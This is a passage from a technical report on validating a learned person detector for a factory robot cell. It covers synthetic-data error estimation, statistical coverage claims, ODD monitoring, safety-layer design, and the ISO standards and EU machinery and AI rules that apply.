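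The estimate is the sum of two averages. The first is the average prediction over many situations from normal operation whose real results nobody has measured. The second is the predictor's average error (real result minus prediction) on situations with measured results. Adding this error removes any consistent bias, as long as the predictor has not trained on the results used to measure its error. To avoid wasting data, the team splits the real tests into groups and, for each group, trains a separate predictor on all the others.

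| Case | Measured results | Other data | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model from the US, tested in Germany | German test drives, in varying numbers | US results; 86,848 German scenes without results | 15 to 20% |
| New version of a driving model | 200 results | 1,000 results from each of five older versions; 257 scenes without results | 38.4% |
| Robot arm stacking blocks | 100 real attempts | 5,000 simulated attempts; 200 photographs of starting positions | Consistent reduction |

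A reduction of 38.4 percent makes 200 results about as informative as 325, but the "real" results in that case came from a more elaborate simulation that stood in for road tests. The robot arm experiment is closer to the factory problem because its results came from a physical arm and the team could not recreate the exact block positions in simulation.

For the robot cell, the method could use ordinary unlabelled recordings. Results from earlier detectors could help the predictor learn which entries are difficult. The tester would still need a random sample of labelled entries from normal operation, because Luo and colleagues require all data in the final estimate to come from there. If that sample contains no misses, the predictor's errors on missed entries remain unknown.

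### Estimating errors from generated data

Other research uses generated data to fill in parts of a small test set. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early example, 3S Testing, for tables of data such as medical records. The method trains a generative model on the real test set, generates many more records for small groups of people, and measures a prediction model's accuracy on those records.

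Synthetic data can improve the estimate even though it adds no new observations. If a test set contains only eight older patients from a minority group, their results alone give a very noisy estimate. The generator learns how age, illness and outcome are related among all patients and applies this to the small group. Across five medical and financial datasets, estimates from synthetic data were closer to the true accuracy for small groups than estimates from the real test data. For groups defined by two features, the average error of the estimates was about 40 percent lower.

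Van Breugel and colleagues also estimated how models would perform on a different population by generating new records with the desired mix of, say, ages. They did this instead of reweighting the real records, which gave noisy results because a few records from a rare group received very large weights. Generating records this way assumes that everything else relates to age in the same way in both populations. In a test with cancer patients, the team trained on American data and estimated the accuracy for British patients with an average error of 0.02, compared with 0.26 for the unadjusted American test set.

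An image of a worker lacks the named columns that a table has for age and diagnosis. The method also needs more than a handful of real examples. If the robot cell's test set includes only one visit by a suited worker, the tester doesn't know how a suit affects detection, and the generator has to infer it from workers in ordinary clothes.

Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, added a mathematical guarantee. They divide the space of possible inputs into regions around the real samples and compare the model's errors on generated and real samples in each region. In simplified form, their theorem says that with high probability

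true error ≥ error on generated data − difference between generated and real errors in the same region − allowances for chance.

Their software generates many samples and keeps those that make the right side as large as possible. On a dataset about bank customers, the method gave a lower limit of 0.096 for a model whose true error was 0.102, while resampling the 500 real test records gave 0.253. This comparison is unfairly favorable to the new method, because the team had drawn 200 of the 500 records from the smaller class regardless of its real share. The resampled figure therefore had the same fault as the half-and-half stress test set, and reweighting might have corrected much of it.

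The theorem also assumes that generated samples fall into each region as often as real data do. The real frequencies are unknown, so the team used the generator's. They had trained the generator on the large dataset they used to calculate the true error, which a tester with few real samples would not have. In a separate simulation, as they made the generator gradually worse, the gap between the limit and the true error grew from 0.015 to 0.037, which is about half of the true error.

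All of these experiments used simulated points or tables, so they provide no direct evidence about images. A lower limit on the failure rate is also not enough to pass a safety function. It can show that a system should fail the test because it misses at least 5 percent of people, but the tester needs an upper limit to pass the system.

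## Deciding what coverage can be claimed

After the tests, someone has to write a claim about the robot cell that a plant manager or an assessor can rely on. The evidence includes failures, coverage percentages, an agreement study and an upper limit for the miss rate. The final document will mislead its readers if it makes a stronger claim than these results support.

### Four claims in rising strength

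| Claim | What has to be true | What synthetic test data can support | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model fails in this situation" | The image is valid and its label correct | The whole claim, for the image itself | The image, not the situation, caused the miss |
| "No failure was found in these listed combinations" | Every combination has valid tests, and nobody removed failures afterwards | The whole claim, if it says the images were synthetic | Readers take it to mean that there are no failures |
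| "The failure rate in this ODD is below *x*" | The tests are independent and match operating frequencies | A more precise estimate, alongside real tests | Conditions or their frequencies change |
| "All real operating conditions are covered" | The list of conditions is complete and stays complete | Nothing about completeness | One unlisted condition occurs |

One valid render in which the model misses a worker is enough to show that it does not detect everyone in the operational design domain (ODD), however many other images it has passed. This result applies only to the model version and threshold tested. To claim that the model misses such workers in the real hall, the tester also has to stage the scene there.

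The second claim describes a past test, so it stays true if the testers keep honest records. Suppose a tester makes 500 images, the model misses the worker in 12, and the tester then discards those 12 as unrealistic. The remaining 488 contain no failures only because the tester removed them. Someone should therefore judge whether each image is realistic without knowing the model's output, and the record should list every discarded image with the reason and give the number of tests per combination.

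The third claim is a prediction. It needs the statistical bound from the representative test set, and it holds only inside the ODD. If *u* is the upper limit for the miss rate inside the ODD and *o* the share of entries that fall outside it, the miss rate over all entries could be as high as

*u* × (1 − *o*) + *o*,

because the system might miss everyone outside the ODD. With *u* = 0.001 and *o* = 0.01, the result is about 0.011, eleven times the figure in the claim. Sensors that stop the arm outside the ODD can reduce this extra risk. Renders alone cannot support this claim for the real cell.

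### Why no test can show that everything is covered

Testing every condition on a list does not show that the list is complete, however many images are rendered. The developer's training data may have the same gaps as the list. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) warns that models are incorrect if their training data leave out important cases. If the developer and the tester work from the same list, the model may be weakest in the conditions that the tests also leave out.

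Recordings from the plant give a rough idea of how much is missing. I. J. Good published a simple estimate in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing:

share of future entries with an unseen condition ≈ *n*₁ / *N*,

where *N* is the number of entries observed and *n*₁ the number of conditions that occurred exactly once. Suppose someone describes all 4,400 entries in a month and finds 22 conditions that occurred only once. About 0.5 percent of future entries will then involve something new. If the system misses just one in a thousand of those people, they alone add 5 × 10⁻⁶ to the miss rate per entry, three times the cell's target.

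The estimate assumes that the plant stays the same, which it rarely does for long.

| Change after the test | Possible effect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New protective suits | The model does not recognise the wearer | Real recordings of the new suits |
| LED lamps replace fluorescent tubes | Flicker, colour and shadows change | Lighting tests and the comparison of renders with photographs |
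| A shelf beside the cell | It hides people from one camera | Entries along the paths behind it |
| A washing station | Steam enters the view | Tests in steam, or a measure that keeps it out |
| New camera software | Exposure or compression changes | Image alterations with the new settings |
| A retrained model | It misses people the old one detected | The whole stress test set and new representative entries |

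These changes remove the grounds for applying the old failure rate to the changed cell, though they don't make the old test records false.

### Monitoring for conditions missing from the ODD

Since no list is complete, the plant has to keep looking for omissions while the cell runs. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), Christensen, Köster and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose deriving the ODD from recordings instead of relying only on experts. They tried the method on artificial data and an aviation case.

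Their software treats each recorded situation as a point whose coordinates are measurements, such as light level and temperature. It places a bell-shaped function around each point *xᵢ*. In the simplest form, the similarity of a new situation *x* to that point is

*αᵢ*(*x*) = exp(−½ × Σ ((*x* − *xᵢ*) / width)²),

where the sum runs over the measurements. The software derives the widths from the distances between neighbouring points. It then combines the similarities into one score:

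*α*(*x*) = 1 − Π (1 − *αᵢ*(*x*)).

The score is close to 1 near any recorded point and falls towards 0 far from all recorded points. A situation is inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold, which the software sets using held-out recordings. If a situation known to be outside the ODD scores too high, the software narrows the nearby bell curves until it no longer does.

Unlike a table of ranges, the method can detect unfamiliar combinations of values. Suppose the robot cell's recordings show dust on the bright day shift and clean air on the dim night shift. For simplicity, take one point from each shift: 900 lux with 30 percent of contrast lost to dust, and 250 lux with none lost. The widths are 100 lux and 10 percentage points. One night, the light is at 250 lux and dust removes 30 percent of the contrast. Both values are within the recorded ranges, so they would pass a check against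 a table. But the nearest point is three widths away, which gives a score of 0.011, so a threshold of 0.3 would flag the entry.

For the cell, it would make sense to use the conditions of the test entries as the recorded points, so that the monitor flags entries unlike any in the test. Some flags will be false, but if the threshold wrongly excludes 1 percent of ordinary entries, the cell's 144 entries a day will produce only one or two false flags a day, few enough for a person to review.

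However, a monitor that measures light and dust won't detect a new suit. An ODD derived from recordings also shows only which conditions occurred, and the model may handle some of them badly. The plant should therefore check the footage from moments when a light barrier responded and the cameras reported nobody. Someone should also watch a random sample of entries, because the automatic triggers can all miss the same situation. A condition that affects one entry in 50 has an 87 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100 random entries.

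According to ISO/IEC, continued learning from observed cases can favour common data over rare but critical conditions. If the developer adds a month of new, ordinary footage to the training set, a rare case such as the suited worker could make up an even smaller share of it. New conditions should go into the ODD and the test set first, so that the tester can measure whether retraining helped.

### A learned model inside the safety function or a safety layer around it

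The evidence needed from testing depends on what else protects the worker. Engineers disagree about whether a learned model should ever be responsible for stopping the machine.

In EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), Michael Bearman argues that AI can make a warehouse more productive, but an independent safety system has to protect people. In a robot cell, for example, light barriers would stop the arm whatever the vision model detects. They would still protect a person in a type of suit missing from the model's training data, because anyone who crosses a beam interrupts it.

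The case for putting the model inside the safety function is that relying on a conventional layer loses much of the benefit the cameras were meant to provide. Light barriers stop the arm for AGVs as well as people, and a barrier at the edge of the cell detects people only as they cross it. If someone restarts the arm while a colleague is still inside, a camera system might prevent an accident that the barrier would not.

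| Design | What the tests must show |
|---|---|
| The model alone stops the arm | The miss rate per entry is below the full target |
| The model and an independent sensor can each stop the arm | The two rarely miss the same person |
| A conventional layer always stops the arm, and the model only slows it earlier | The layer meets the target by itself, and the model cannot delay or disable it |
| The model can switch the conventional layer off for AGVs | The model almost never takes a person, or a person beside an AGV, for an AGV alone |

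With the model alone, the cell's target of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ requires about 1.8 million independent entries without a miss. If a second sensor detects 999 of every 1,000 people the model misses, the model may miss 1.7 in 1,000 entries, and about 1,800 independent entries without a miss would be enough.

The figure of 999 in 1,000 has to hold for the people the model misses, who may be unusually hard to detect. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3,000 independent cases in which the model misses someone, with the second sensor detecting the person every time. Much of the argument for a light barrier can rest on physics, but the motion detector has no such support because it can miss the same crouching worker as the model.

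The last design in the table is easy to mistake for the third. It still has the light barriers, but the model's output controls when they are active. If the model detects an approaching AGV but misses the worker walking behind it, the barrier stays off and the arm keeps moving. This makes the model part of the safety function again, so the tester has to treat every AGV entry with a person nearby as a demand.

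On present evidence, the separate layer is the safer choice for the robot cell, because no one has run a test of close to 1.8 million entries there. Synthetic data suit this design well because the tester can use them to find situations in which the model causes needless stops or slows the arm too late, without having to derive a tiny failure rate from them.

### What assessors work from

An assessor judging a learned person detector has guidance but no complete set of rules. The main document on AI and functional safety is ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, quoted above. It covers both architectures and suggests, among other things, supervising a learned system to keep it within safe limits. As a technical report, it describes methods but sets no requirements that a product could pass or fail.

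The report's chapter on verification has sections on the limits of test coverage, on coping with too little data, and on virtual and physical testing. Rendered tests of the robot cell come under virtual testing. Since the report sets no pass mark, the tester has to justify the renders with evidence from the cell itself, such as an agreement study.

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 supplements the road vehicle standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It treats a dataset as a product with its own life cycle, from requirements through checking to maintenance. A factory tester can apply this approach by recording what a rendered test set is for, who checked it and which changes make it out of date. The result cannot be converted into a performance level, because car makers rate risk on a different scale, which includes how well a driver could control the situation.

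ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is unfinished. Part 1 is meant to contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to the project entry for DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3 was still a committee draft in April 2026, so its content may change.

TR 5469 covers AI systems used to "design and develop" safety functions, and Part 1 adds "verify" to that scope. A generative model that makes test images helps to verify a safety function, so it seems to fall within the new scope. A tester who uses one should be ready to explain which model it was, what data its developer trained it on and how people checked its images.

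### EU law and the frozen model

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that machinery placed on the market before then must comply with the older Machinery Directive. The new law requires a third party to assess separately sold safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", as well as machines with such a system built in.

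The third party is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. *Regulierte Intelligenz* (Gorenflos López, 2025) lists the permitted routes: examining a sample product, approving the manufacturer's whole quality system or inspecting a single unit. Inspecting a single unit would suit a one-off robot cell. If the learned system is built into a machine, the notified body assesses only that system, according to *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, 2026).

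The AI Act was to add its own requirements for high-risk systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Most of the Act's rules therefore no longer apply directly to machines. Instead, the European Commission must use delegated acts to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on data, accuracy, record-keeping and monitoring after sale, among others. These delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act.

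Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the period in between a "two-year limbo" and objects that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. But EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the existing health and safety requirements still apply in full. Both are right, but testers do face a gap, because the detailed rules on test data are still to come.

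The AI Act's data rules require test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete for the intended purpose. If the delegated acts keep this wording, a rendered stress test set will not meet the requirement on its own, because it is not representative. The amended Act also mentions synthetic data in a rule that no longer covers machinery. The rule lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data to look for bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. It treats synthetic data as a way to protect privacy and does not address how well they predict real performance.

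Whether the cell's vision model needs a notified body depends on the word "self-evolving", which the Regulation doesn't define. The developer trains the model and fixes its parameters before installing it, so it learns nothing after installation. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that such a model still counts as self-evolving because its behaviour was learned rather than programmed. Intertek sells assessments, so it benefits from a broad reading. But its argument has some force, because the risk in the cell comes from learned behaviour that nobody specified, and freezing the parameters doesn't remove that risk.

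The wording better supports the view that not every trained model is self-evolving. If every one were, the law could have used the term "machine learning" alone. IBF Solutions quotes a passage of the Regulation that tells manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour after it goes on the market, but a frozen model has no such evolution.

Recital 55, an explanatory passage that Gorenflos López quotes, exempts software that can neither learn nor evolve and that is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen model can neither learn nor evolve, but whether anyone "programmed" it is debatable, so the recital does not settle whether it is exempt. Gorenflos López notes that many intermediate cases are possible between the two extremes.

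The people writing the official guide have not agreed either. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* recorded a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the drafts on this subject still lacked full approval by October. The official guide will not be binding in any case. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four industry associations had asked for a delay of at least 24 months because the meaning was unclear. Trade unions objected, and the associations later dropped the request without giving a reason.

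The dispute may matter less for a camera system sold as a separate safety component. Part B of the same annex lists protective devices that detect people. Manufacturers may assess Part B products themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they must use a notified body, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The Commission also plans to restrict older standards where they do not cover new requirements such as those on AI. Until a suitable standard exists, a learned person detector may need a notified body whichever reading is correct, so its manufacturer should plan for one.

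An assessment will also require records. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) explains that manufacturers of self-evolving machinery must ensure the system logs its safety-relevant decisions. The same logs can supply the measurements and footage for monitoring.

### A weak and a defensible statement

The following invented statement about the robot cell sounds precise but supports very little:

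> The person detection system covers 100 percent of operating conditions and achieved 99.9 percent accuracy on 100,000 test images.

The 100 percent refers only to pairs of conditions on a particular list, but the statement reads as if it covered everything that can happen in the hall. At the stated accuracy, the model can be wrong on 100 images, and all of them could show the same worker, for whom the arm did not stop. The statement also leaves out that the images were rendered, how many different people they showed and which version of the model processed them.

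A defensible version is longer. Its results are also invented:

> In September 2026, we tested version 3.2 of the vision model, at a detection threshold of 0.50, on 3,000 real entries into this cell by 60 workers in ordinary work clothes. The system requested a stop in time on every entry. If the entries are independent, its miss rate under these conditions is below 0.1 percent per entry, with 95 percent confidence. If only the 60 workers count as independent, the limit is 5 percent. We also tested rendered entries covering every pair of conditions in the attached list, except pairs that include fire protection suits, and found no misses. We did not use the renders to calculate the miss rate. These results do not apply to people in fire protection suits, whom the model often missed in staged photographs, or to steam, which we did not test. The light barriers remain in use and stop the arm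 whatever the cameras report. If the model, cameras, lighting, work clothes or layout change, the results no longer apply until we have repeated the affected tests.

An assessor can check each sentence against a record, and a plant manager can tell which changes require a call to the tester.
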